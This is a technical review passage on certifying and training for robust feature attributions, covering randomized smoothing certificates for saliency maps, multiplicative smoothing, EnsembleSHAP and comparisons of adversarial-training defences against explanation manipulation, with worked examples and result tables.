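Heavy smoothing makes the striped model look like a simple average, here $(a+b)/2$, just as it does with the model that takes the larger of two risk measures. The striped model's output never differs from this average by more than 0.5, but after smoothing, an auditor no longer has evidence of whether the model switches between features from one applicant to the next.

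## Certificates for attributions

A certificate has to cover inputs that nobody has tried, whereas a failed attack shows only that one attacker, using one method and a limited number of steps, didn't find a damaging input. Nobody can compute the worst case for a large network, so researchers alter the attribution method or the model until they can prove a bound. Most use randomized smoothing, which was first developed to protect a classifier's predictions. Researchers have also used it to certify circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task.

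### How randomized smoothing produces a guarantee

Suppose a classifier labels photographs as "cat" or "dog".

1. Add noise. Make many copies of the photograph and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value.
2. Vote. Run the classifier on each copy and count the labels. The smoothed classifier returns the label with the most votes. If the output is a number instead of a label, take the average.
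3. Bound the vote share. The copies are only a sample, so the true share may be lower than the observed one. If 960 of 1,000 copies come out as "cat", Hoeffding's inequality gives 99.9% confidence that the true share is at least 90%.
4. Derive a radius. If $p_A$ is a lower bound on the winner's share and $p_B$ an upper bound on the runner-up's, the smoothed label stays the same for every change to the photograph with a Euclidean length below

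$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, $R$ is $1.28\sigma$, or 0.19 for $\sigma=0.15$.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this bound in 2019. When an attacker shifts the photograph, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. For a given share of the cloud classified as "cat", that label loses votes fastest when its region ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's path. If the share is 90%, this boundary is $1.28\sigma$ from the cloud's centre, so the attacker has to shift the photograph at least that far to end the majority, whatever the region's shape.

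The proof uses no information about the network's internals, so it works for any classifier. But the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which can give different answers from the original.

### Bounding the overlap between two maps

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) applied the idea to saliency maps. Its certificate is a lower bound on how many of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels remain in the top $K$ after any input change of length at most $\rho$. Ghorbani and colleagues' top-k attack is designed to reduce this overlap.

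Let $\bar h_i(x)$ be pixel $i$'s score, between 0 and 1, averaged over the noisy copies. Levine and colleagues prove that $\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i)$ can move by at most $\rho/\sigma$. In the worst case one pixel's score falls by that much while a rival's rises by the same amount, so pixel $i$ is sure to stay above pixel $j$ if

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar h_i(x)\big)-\frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\Big)\ge\bar h_j(x)$$

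If this inequality holds between the $m$-th and $(2K-m)$-th ranked pixels, at least $m$ of the top $K$ pixels stay in the top $K$.

The table below is for an image of six pixels with $K=3$ and $\rho/\sigma=0.25$. The second column gives average scores, and the other two give the lowest and highest values an attacker could produce.

| Pixel | Score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
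| 2 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Pixels 1 and 2 can't fall below pixels 4, 5 and 6, so both stay in the top three. Pixels 3 and 4 could swap places. The certificate is therefore two out of three. The formula gives the same result because for $m=2$ the left side is 0.70, which exceeds the fourth pixel's 0.45.

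For real maps, the certificate must also allow for sampling error. With 50 noisy copies, each SmoothGrad score for a standard ImageNet photograph can be off by up to 0.395, so the certificate can separate two scores only if they differ by at least 0.79 on a scale of 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduces the maximum error to 0.031.

Even then, SmoothGrad's certificates were nearly useless. A likely reason is that a few pixels have very large gradients, so scaling the largest to 1 leaves most of the others bunched near zero. Levine and colleagues fixed this by sparsifying each noisy map before averaging. They set a chosen fraction of pixels, those with the highest scores, to 1 and the rest to 0. A pixel's average is then the share of noisy copies in which it is set to 1, and these shares spread out enough to give useful certificates. A relaxed version that kept some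 of the original scores and set only the top 1% of pixels to 1 was nearly as good.

However, sparsifying makes attributions less sensitive to differences in how models reason. Suppose one lender's model gives a neighbourhood score a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1, another lender's model does the reverse, and both ignore two other features. If the method sets the top two scores to 1 and the rest to 0, both models get the map $(1,1,0,0)$ with a perfect certificate, although one relies almost entirely on neighbourhood and the other on income.

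The certified changes are also tiny. The ImageNet certificates use $\rho=0.03$, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Within that limit, an attacker who altered only one of a photograph's 150,528 colour values could change it by a little under 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Ghorbani and colleagues' attack could alter all of them by 8, a change about 400 times as large in Euclidean distance.

A weak certificate doesn't prove that a map is fragile. When Levine and colleagues attacked maps of CIFAR-10 images, the relaxed version of their method held up much better than SmoothGrad. A variant of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients also held up much better, although its certificates on ImageNet were nearly zero. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the certificate was also loose for larger perturbations.

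### A verdict for each pixel

An auditor who learns that at least half of the top pixels are safe still doesn't know which half. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. They treat the map as a segmentation, the task of assigning a label to every pixel of an image. In each noisy copy, a pixel gets the label 1 if its score is in the top $K$ per cent and 0 otherwise. If more than a share $\tau$ of the copies agree, the pixel keeps that label. If not, the method abstains. Every label it does assign holds for all input changes shorter than

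$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

With the usual settings of $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$, $R$ is about 0.10. If pixel values again run from 0 to 1, the attacker can change about ten colour values by 8/255 each. Doubling the radius requires doubling the noise or raising the threshold to about 91%, and either change makes it harder to certify a pixel. Abstention is useful in an audit because it separates pixels that are reliably unimportant from those whose importance is unclear.

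Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 photographs that the classifiers recognised with high confidence. To measure localisation, they joined four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and generated an explanation for one class. They computed the share of certified important pixels that lay in the correct quarter. Pixels chosen at random would score 25%.

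When the researchers computed attributions at the input layer, plain gradients and integrated gradients had some of the best localisation scores but almost no certified pixels. The localisation score counts only certified pixels, so those high scores are based on a tiny part of each map. The methods that best combined certification and localisation were layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes.

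Most methods had many more certified pixels at the network's final layer. Plain gradients at that layer had one of the highest certification rates in the study, but their localisation was no better than random. On ResNet-18 they produced almost the same grid-like pattern for every photograph, which is close to a constant heatmap.

The certification rate can also mislead because it includes pixels certified as unimportant. With $K=5$, a method could certify 95% of an image without certifying any important pixels. Anani and colleagues found that lowering $K$ shifted certification from important pixels to unimportant ones.

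Anani and colleagues tested faithfulness by deleting the certified important pixels and recording the fall in the model's confidence. At the input layer, relevance propagation and RISE produced the steepest falls. At the final layer, the gradient maps also produced steep falls, despite highlighting the wrong places. They suspect that deleting pixels in a regular grid disrupts the classifier wherever the grid lies. If so, a map can pass the deletion test without identifying what the model relies on.

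Pixel certificates could help an auditor compare models. If a pixel is certified as important for one model and unimportant for another, no input change within the radius can reverse that difference, so the auditor could rule out small perturbations of the photograph as its cause. The certificates would not distinguish models that rely on the same pixels to different degrees.

### Predictions that survive more context

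Multiplicative smoothing protects the prediction an explanation is supposed to support. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) treats an explanation as a set of selected features and replaces all other features with zero. In its opening example, a classifier still recognises a goldfish from the quarter of the image that SHAP ranks highest. Restoring one more patch of 28 by 28 pixels changes the prediction to "axolotl", which suggests that the selected quarter wasn't enough to determine the prediction.

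Xue and colleagues call an explanation stable if restoring any combination of the missing features leaves the prediction unchanged. Checking this directly is infeasible. For example, if an explanation selects 49 of an image's 196 patches, there are $2^{147}$ combinations to try. They therefore certify two weaker properties. Incremental stability with radius $r$ means that adding up to $r$ features to the selected set never changes the prediction. Decremental stability with radius $r$ means that removing up to $r$ unselected features from the full input never changes the prediction.

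To make a certificate possible, they replace the classifier with an average over randomly masked inputs, in which each feature survives with probability $\lambda$. Adding one feature to the explanation can affect only the masks that keep that feature, which are a share $\lambda$ of the total. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so the average moves by at most $\lambda$. Adding $r$ features can thus lower the leading class by at most $\lambda r$ and raise the runner-up by the same amount. If the two classes have probabilities $g_A$ and $g_B$, the certified radius is

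$$r=\frac{g_A-g_B}{2\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=1/4$ and probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, $r$ is 1.7, which covers one added feature. Heavier masking, with $\lambda=1/8$, would probably make the model less confident, but with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1, $r$ would still rise to 2.4, which covers two added features.

Random masking is used here because it only removes features. Gaussian noise would be unsuitable, since adding it to the mask would make hidden features partly visible and give the classifier evidence that the explanation had left out. Random masking also allows an exact calculation. The proof depends only on each feature's own probability of surviving, so Xue and colleagues can choose a small, structured set of masks and compute the average without sampling error.

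The radius cannot exceed $1/(2\lambda)$, because probabilities differ by at most 1. Full stability follows if both weaker properties hold with a radius of at least half the number of unselected features. With 147 unselected patches, this condition requires a radius of at least 74, and therefore a $\lambda$ of at most 1/148. The classifier would then receive only 1.3 patches at a time on average, which makes full stability impractical.

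An ordinary attribution method can supply the selected features. Xue and colleagues add features in order of their scores until the set reproduces the original prediction and reaches the desired radii. Selecting every feature always works, but that explanation is useless.

This kind of stability is closer to faithfulness than to input stability. It tests whether the chosen features are enough for the prediction, but it doesn't limit how much the choice changes on a slightly different input. It also doesn't guarantee discriminative sensitivity. Suppose one lender's model rejects applicants with either of two warning flags, while another's looks only at the first flag. For an applicant with both flags, the explanation "flag one" is perfectly stable under both models, even though they reason differently.

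### Estimating the risk by sampling

Xue and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, but Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) later call the trade-offs severe and the certificates conservative in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*. A large radius needs a small $\lambda$, which leaves the classifier with only a small part of each input and makes classes hard to tell apart.

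Their alternative, soft stability, replaces the worst case with a probability. Let $\alpha$ be the selected set, and let $\alpha'$ be a random set formed by adding up to $r$ features to it, with every such set equally likely. The stability rate is

$$s_r=\Pr_{\alpha'}\big[\,f \text{ predicts the same class from } \alpha' \text{ as from } \alpha\,\big]$$

An auditor can estimate this rate by drawing $N$ random additions and counting how many leave the prediction unchanged. The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

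$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, 150 samples are enough, however many features the input has. The method also works on the original classifier, so it doesn't reduce accuracy.

A high stability rate gives little protection against an attacker, who chooses the worst addition instead of a random one. With 147 unselected patches, there are 529,544 ways to add up to three. If all 150 sampled additions leave the prediction unchanged, the auditor can be 90% confident that at most about 1.5% of all possible additions would change it. That still allows for some 8,000 harmful additions. Jin and colleagues overstate the result when they describe a test of this kind as certifying hard stability, their name for the worst-case version, though they acknowledge that their guarantees are statistical and may not be enough when the stakes are high.

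Soft stability is more useful than worst-case certificates for comparing explanations. Jin and colleagues tested attribution methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,653 tweets, selecting the top quarter of features. On the image classifiers, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than integrated gradients and another gradient-based method, and all four scored higher than a random selection. On the language model RoBERTa, the methods had similar stability rates. The worst-case certificates barely differed between methods on any model.

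Sampling does not require smoothing, but mild smoothing, with a $\lambda$ of 0.5 or more, often helped. Stability rates generally rose, most clearly for two ResNet image classifiers, and accuracy fell less than it did at $\lambda=0.25$. The two transformers in the study lost accuracy more gradually than the ResNets, probably because their training already involved masked inputs. At these mild settings, the worst-case formula certifies essentially nothing, since its radius is at most one feature even for a completely confident classifier. Mild smoothing is therefore the better choice for anyone who can accept a probability instead of a worst-case guarantee.

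Jin and colleagues explain the effect by writing the classifier as a sum of terms, each of which counts only when a particular set of features is present. Smoothing multiplies the weight of a term that needs $t$ features by $\lambda^t$, because the mask must keep all $t$ of them. They use this to prove that smoothing raises a lower bound on the stability rate, though the rate itself need not rise.

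The same calculation shows that an auditor could miss rules that combine several features. At $\lambda=0.25$, a single feature's own effect keeps a quarter of its weight, but a rule that needs three features together keeps only 1/64. If a lender's model penalises one particular combination of age, neighbourhood and occupation, the smoothed model will hardly show it. At $\lambda=0.5$, the single-feature effect keeps half its weight and the three-feature rule keeps an eighth, so milder smoothing hides fewer differences between models.

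### Exposing the words that changed a decision

Levine et al. and Anani et al. certify that an attribution map stays stable for every input within a given radius, even where the model's prediction changes. A certificate with a large enough radius would therefore help an attacker who wants to change the prediction while preserving the explanation.

*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) offers the opposite guarantee. If someone changes a text's classification by changing a few words, the explanation must include at least a certain number of those words among its highest-ranked. Wang and Jia describe this as the first proof against explanation-preserving attacks.

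The guarantee applies to a classifier that already works by voting. For a text of $d$ words, it repeatedly keeps a random group of $k$ words and masks the rest. A base model labels each group, and the most common label wins. Word $i$'s importance for the winning label $\hat y$ is

$$\alpha_i=\frac1k\Pr(\text{the group contains } i \text{ and votes } \hat y)=\frac1d\Pr(\text{the group votes } \hat y\mid \text{it contains } i)$$

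EnsembleSHAP splits each group's vote equally among its $k$ words, so the scores add up to the winning label's share of the votes. Wang and Jia prove that these scores also rank the words in the same order as Shapley values for the voting classifier. Computing those Shapley values directly could take a million runs of the base model for one text, because each of 1,000 or more altered texts would need its own 1,000 votes. EnsembleSHAP reuses votes the classifier has already collected and takes about 0.03 seconds.

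Suppose an attacker may change at most $T$ words and the explanation lists the top $e$ words. The certified detection size is a lower bound on how many changed words appear in that list in any such attack that changes the label.

For example, suppose the classifier reads a 20-word review four words at a time. 65% of the votes are for "positive" and 35% for "negative", and each word's importance for "negative" is between 0.010 and 0.025. The attacker changes one word, and the classifier's label becomes "negative".

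At least 15% of the groups must have switched to "negative" to close the 30-point gap. Only groups that contain the changed word can switch, and a quarter of each vote goes to that word. Its importance for "negative" therefore rises by at least $0.15/4=0.0375$, to at least 0.0475. An unchanged word shares only 3/19 of its groups with the changed one, so it gains at most $\frac{1}{20}\cdot\frac{3}{19}=0.0079$ and reaches at most 0.0329. The changed word must therefore rank first, so the certificate holds even if the explanation lists only one word.

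The theorem extends this comparison to several changed words. The guarantee is stronger when the original vote is more decisive, because the attacker has to switch more groups. It is weaker when some words start with very low scores for the new label, because the attacker can hide the changes in those words.

Wang and Jia tested the method on 200 texts from each of three datasets: short film-review sentences (SST-2), full reviews (IMDb) and news items (AG News). The classifier dropped 80% of the words before each vote and correctly labelled 79% of the unaltered texts in SST-2, 85.5% in IMDb and 91% in AG News. One attack poisoned the training data so that the model would react to a meaningless trigger word, then inserted that word three times. The other replaced words with synonyms until the label changed. The table gives the share of inserted or replaced words that appeared in the top ten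 when the attack succeeded.

| Attack and method | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger words, EnsembleSHAP | 100% | 93% | 98% |
| Trigger words, Shapley values | 99% | 61% | 94% |
| Synonyms, EnsembleSHAP | 84% | 29% | 53% |
| Synonyms, Shapley values | 86% | 24% | 52% |

The synonym figures for IMDb are low partly because that attack replaced 14 words on average, and a list of ten can't hold them all. The explanation also doesn't mark which of the listed words the attacker changed, so a reader will notice a nonsense word but could easily overlook a plausible synonym.

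EnsembleSHAP also did well on faithfulness, which Wang and Jia measured as the share of texts whose label changed when they deleted the highest-ranked words. Deleting the top 10% from unaltered IMDb reviews changed 60% of the labels, compared with 30% for Shapley values. After the synonym attack, the figures were 98% and 84.5%. The comparison favours EnsembleSHAP because, to save time, the researchers computed the Shapley values for the base model but tested them on the voting classifier.

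All these figures come from tests against particular attacks. The certified detection rate is the share of changed words guaranteed to appear in the list. On the text datasets, it rose when the list was longer and fell when the attacker could change more words. Wang and Jia also tried the method on three image datasets, treating patches as features, dropping 95% of them before each vote and listing the top 5%. The average certified detection rate was between 86% and 96% with one altered patch, and between 63% and 84% with five.

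A higher dropping rate raises the certified detection rate because each vote depends on fewer words. But faithfulness fell at a dropping rate of 0.9 because, Wang and Jia explain, the classifier becomes insensitive to the deletion of important words. An SST-2 sentence has about 21 words, so at this rate each vote depends on only two of them and cannot reflect a three-word phrase.

### Certified maps of an altered model

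These guarantees all take the model as given, so they do little to restrict a dishonest provider who can alter it. An example is the bank that added a multiple of "0.4 times income minus taxes" to its score. The altered model is linear, so its gradient, now dominated by income and taxes, is the same for every applicant and every noisy copy. If the method sets the two largest absolute scores to 1, it always selects income and taxes rather than gender. The resulting map, which marks gender as unimportant, gets a perfect certificate for input changes of any size.

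The same problem would arise on images with Heo and colleagues' fine-tuned networks. If a network's GradCAM map highlights the border of every photograph, noise may barely change the map, and the pixel method could certify the border as important.

In a scaffolding attack, Slack and colleagues' model applies a biased rule to real records and a harmless one to artificial queries. If the provider makes decisions with that model directly and uses random masking only to produce the explanation, most of the masked copies will trigger the harmless rule, and the certificate will describe that rule's behaviour. Multiplicative smoothing and EnsembleSHAP are designed for a classifier that also makes its decisions from masked copies. With such a classifier, the harmless rule would decide most real cases too, and the provider would lose most of the benefit of hiding the biased one. The auditor would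 still have to verify that the provider makes its decisions with the smoothed classifier.

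## Training experiments on whether robust models keep informative attributions

A provider who is still training a model can try to make the network itself steadier, so that its ordinary attributions are hard to manipulate. One approach is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked inputs:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}_C(w,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

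The inner maximization looks for the most damaging perturbation $\delta$ to an input $x$ with label $y$. The outer minimization adjusts the weights $w$ to limit the damage. This formula doesn't include explanations. The other approach adds a penalty to the training loss that grows when a small perturbation moves the attribution or when the model is strongly curved. Some methods combine the two approaches.

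Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, show why training might help with a model that has a single unit, $f(x)=g(w^{T}x)$. For any two inputs,

$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|\le \sup|g''|\;\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\|$$

so smaller weights and a gentler activation both limit how fast the map can change. Halving the weights cuts the bound to a quarter.

*Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* (Tan and Tian, 2023) proves more generally that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model gets robust explanations "for free". If the model isn't robust, smoothing makes its explanations more robust but can also make them less faithful, a trade-off the paper proves for SmoothGrad. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) argues similarly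 that GradCAM gets its smooth maps by explaining a simplified stand-in for the network.

This is compatible with Yeh and colleagues' finding that modest smoothing can improve stability and faithfulness together. When they widened SmoothGrad's noise on handwritten digits, max-sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then rose.

"Robust" has to mean more than a steady output, though. The function $0.01\sin(1000x)$ stays between −0.01 and 0.01, but its gradient varies between −10 and 10. Experiments are needed to determine whether adversarial training also removes small, rapid oscillations like these.

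### Nine defences on one network

Hahnemann and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology ran the broadest comparison. They trained three copies of ResNet20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned them with nine defences against attacks on GradCAM maps.

- PGD-AT, TRADES and MART are ordinary adversarial training. PGD-AT trains on attacked images, TRADES also penalises differences between the predictions on clean and attacked images, and MART gives extra weight to images the model gets wrong.
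- X-PGD-AT, X-TRADES and X-MART are the researchers' explanation-aware versions, which add a penalty on the map. The first turned out to be equivalent to an existing method called FAR.
- RAR is an older explanation-aware method, which they adapted to GradCAM.
- ATEX and CRC perturb training images without searching for the worst case. CRC uses random noise. ATEX moves the image at right angles to the gradient, and *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021), which introduced it, describes this as an implicit way to regularise the explanation.

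The main test was an attack that tried to turn every map into a square without changing the model's prediction. The attacker had full access to the defended model, could change each pixel by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and took 500 steps. Seven people judged sample maps to set the cut-off for counting a map as fooled. For the explanation-aware methods, the table shows models trained against this attack. The last column gives the average squared distance between the original network's maps and the defended network's maps on clean images.

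| Defence | Clean accuracy | Maps fooled | Distance from original maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 99.8% | 0 |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.044 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% | 0.036 |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% | 0.047 |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0% | 99.9% | 0.099 |
| X-TRADES | 88.1% | 0.2% | 0.045 |
| X-MART | 83.5% | 69.2% | 0.095 |
| RAR | 87.1% | 98.3% | 0.093 |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% | 0.050 |
| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% | 0.108 |

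Ordinary adversarial training almost eliminated the attack (the paper rounds its fooling rates to 0%), even though the training doesn't use explanations. When the attacker's only goal was to change the attribution map as much as possible, the average squared change fell from 0.329 without a defence to about 0.02 with adversarial training.

Hahnemann and colleagues report that existing techniques lower accuracy by 5 to 22 percentage points, and the three ordinary methods lowered it by 12 to 17. A lender or hospital would be unlikely to accept such a large loss for better heatmaps.

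They conclude that ordinary adversarial training is superior to specialised, explanation-aware defences, but their own transfer experiments make this less clear. The explanation-aware defences did badly when trained on attacks that leave the prediction unchanged, but much better when trained on dual attacks, which also change the prediction. After dual-attack training, all four had fooling rates between 0% and 1.3% on the attack in the table, and clean accuracy between 78% and 82%. They roughly matched the ordinary methods at protecting explanation maps and had slightly higher clean accuracy, but they took about six times as long to train and were a little worse at protecting predictions.

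X-TRADES is an exception even in the table, with almost no fooled maps and a loss of only four points. But that version hardly protects the model's decisions, as its accuracy fell to 3% under a dual attack.

The attack steered each image towards the correct label rather than towards the model's own prediction. PGD-AT classified 76% of clean images and 96% of attacked ones correctly, so the "prediction-preserving" attack corrected a mistake on about a fifth of the images. Correcting those mistakes took some of the attacker's effort, which may make the defences look slightly stronger than they are.

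In the network trained with TRADES, the attribution maps were more stable than the decisions. Under an explanation-preserving attack, its accuracy fell from 80% to 31%, but the maps of attacked images still had an average correlation of 0.89 with those of the clean images. The undefended network's accuracy fell to 0%. Even with the defense, an auditor who relied on the maps to detect tampered decisions would miss many of them.

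These findings come from one small network, one attribution method and 32-by-32-pixel images. Hahnemann and colleagues expect them to generalise, but *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. It reports that adversarial training protects attributions more effectively on CIFAR-10 than on larger datasets.

### Whether the robust maps still mean anything

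A network that produced the same map for every picture would pass all these attack tests. Some training methods even reward this. In the general form Hahnemann and colleagues give it, RAR penalises the difference between the map of an image $x$ and the map of its attacked version $\tilde x$, and a constant map makes that penalty zero. X-TRADES adds a second term that ties the new map to the map under the original weights $w_0$:

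$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRADES}}+\lambda_1 D\big(\Phi(w,x),\Phi(w_0,x)\big)+\lambda_2 D\big(\Phi(w,x),\Phi(w,\tilde x)\big)$$

The last column of the table shows the corresponding check after training. The distances for the ordinary methods were 0.036 to 0.047. Their maps had an average correlation of 0.71 to 0.78 with the original maps, and a structural similarity of 0.50 to 0.58. The maps changed a good deal but are clearly not blank.

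The check is less likely to catch a map that always highlights the middle of the picture, because CIFAR-10 objects are usually there. Comparing the original maps with their average would show how well such a fixed map scores, but the study doesn't include that baseline.

A bigger problem is that Hahnemann and colleagues call this distance "fidelity", although it compares the maps of two different models. Suppose a credit model relies mostly on income, with the map $(0.9,\,0.1)$, and robust training makes it rely mostly on savings. The check would then count a faithful map of the new model, $(0.1,\,0.9)$, as damaged and give a perfect score to a false map that still shows $(0.9,\,0.1)$.

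The study's three networks retrained with ordinary adversarial training each lost at least 12 points of accuracy, so they classify at least 12% of images differently from the original network. Bhusal and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that adversarially trained networks rely more on shapes. An auditor should therefore want to see some change in the attribution maps.

Resemblance to the old maps is better evidence of preserved reasoning for some defences than for others. PGD-AT, TRADES and MART have no loss term involving the map, so if their maps resemble the old ones, a likely reason is that the network still relies on similar parts of the input. X-TRADES directly optimises for the resemblance. Its $\lambda_1$ term has the same form as Heo and colleagues' location fooling, with the old map in place of the attacker's mask. Training on this term could preserve the network's reasoning,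 or it could make the network reproduce its old map regardless of what it now relies on. Distinguishing these possibilities would require testing the maps against the new network's behaviour.

### Sparser maps, and a disputed loss of stability

Bhusal and colleagues ran such a test, comparing ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra block that blurs the network's internal feature maps. For a feature map $A$ and a Gaussian blur $G$, the block outputs $A+\mathrm{Conv}(G(A))$, where the convolution learns how to remix the blurred channels. The blur is part of the network that makes the decisions, unlike the softplus copy that Dombrowski and colleagues used only for explanations.

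The faithfulness test removed each image's highest-scoring pixels, filled the gaps with plausible values and measured how far the network's performance fell. On CIFAR-10, integrated gradients scored 0.42 with ordinary training and 0.49 with adversarial training, with or without the blur (higher is better). Plain gradients scored 0.20 with ordinary training, 0.23 with adversarial training and 0.24 with the blur added. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. On FashionMNIST, the score for integrated gradients fell from 0.32 to 0.31 with adversarial training, and to 0.28 with the blur added.

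So the maps still contained information after robust training. But these scores compare different networks, and a network that is very sensitive to missing pixels will score high with almost any map. Comparing each map with randomly chosen pixels on the same network would separate the map's information from the network's sensitivity, but the study doesn't report that comparison.

Its main finding is that adversarial training makes maps sparser but less stable. The table gives the results for plain gradients under ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with blur, in that order. Sparsity runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value means fewer pixels hold most of the score. A lower instability ratio is better.

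| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Sparsity | Instability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |

"Less stable" needs care here. When the researchers added random noise to images and kept only those with the same prediction, adversarial training made the maps more stable, and the blur improved them further. What got worse is relative output stability, the ratio in the last column:

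$$\mathrm{ROS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\big\|\big(\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\big)/\Phi(x)\big\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\,\epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

Here $z$ is the vector of raw class scores, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Suppose that under the same noise an ordinary network's map changes by 20% and its class scores by 2, while a robust network's map changes by 10% and its class scores by 0.5. The ratios are 0.1 and 0.2, so the robust network is rated twice as bad even though its map changed half as much. This happens because its class scores changed only a quarter as much.

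Sparsity can also raise the ratio. The numerator divides each pixel's change by that pixel's original score, and a sparse map has many scores near zero. A pixel that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a 100% change, even though the difference is invisible. The reported loss of stability could therefore come largely from how the ratio is calculated, and it doesn't show that an attacker can change a robust network's map more.

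By this ratio, the blur recovered about two-thirds of the lost stability on FashionMNIST, most of it on ImageNette, and almost none on CIFAR-10, so it's also an exaggeration to say that the blur restores stability.

Bhusal and colleagues then showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, agreement that the map gave enough information to understand the decision averaged 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with the blur. Trust in the classification averaged 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, in the same order. The students evidently preferred the maps from the last two methods, but they were not asked to work out what the network relied on. They also put more trust in networks that were about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary images, which is worrying for an audit.

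### Protecting the order of the top features

A notice to a rejected applicant lists only the main reasons, so the order of the scores can matter more than their size. Suppose an attribution map scores income at 0.50, savings at 0.48 and age at 0.10. Swapping the income and savings scores moves the map by less than 0.03 but makes savings the top reason. Raising the income score from 0.50 to 0.90 instead would move the map by 0.40, and income would still be the top reason.

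Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, therefore propose a penalty, called R2ET, that protects the ranking. Number the features from the highest score to the lowest, and let $h_{ij}(x)=\Phi_i(x)-\Phi_j(x)$ be the gap between two of them. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C-\lambda_1\sum_{i\le k}\sum_{j>k}h_{ij}(x)+\lambda_2\|H(x)\|$$

The first added term rewards wide gaps between the top $k$ features and the rest. The second penalises the matrix of second derivatives $H$, which determines how fast the gradient changes. A perturbation cannot swap the order of two features if it is shorter than the gap between them divided by the fastest rate at which that gap can close. For example, if the gap is 0.2 and closes by at most 4 per unit of distance, the order cannot change within a distance of 0.05.

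That would be a certificate if anyone could compute the fastest rate over a whole neighbourhood. R2ET only estimates the curvature at the training inputs, so it encourages stable rankings without certifying them. But it needs only two extra backward passes per training step, while adversarial training can need 40.

The next table shows the percentage of top features that stayed in the top group under an attack on the ranking. The top group has eight features for the first three datasets, which are tabular, and 50 for the others. ADHD is a dataset of brain networks.

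| Dataset | Ordinary | Curvature penalty only | Gap reward only | R2ET (both) | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.6 | 87.1 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 68.4 |
| Bank | 83.0 | 78.4 | 100.0 | 80.4 | 80.0 |
| COMPAS | 84.2 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 84.2 |
| MNIST | 59.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 85.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5 | 77.1 | 67.3 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| ADHD | 45.5 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 71.6 | 59.4 |

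R2ET clearly helped on ADHD. On other datasets, one of its two parts often accounted for most of the benefit. The curvature penalty alone was about as good on the two image datasets in the table, and the full method was worse than ordinary training on the Bank data. Softplus units alone reached 99.5% on COMPAS, more than any version of R2ET. Chance overlap also inflates the tabular figures. COMPAS has 16 features here, so two random groups of eight would share four on average.

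The models in the comparison had almost the same predictive performance as the ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues applied three faithfulness tests and concluded that R2ET's explanations are faithful. However, the gap reward pushes the network to depend more on whichever features already rank highest, so the attributions may be steadier partly because the model now makes decisions on a narrower basis.

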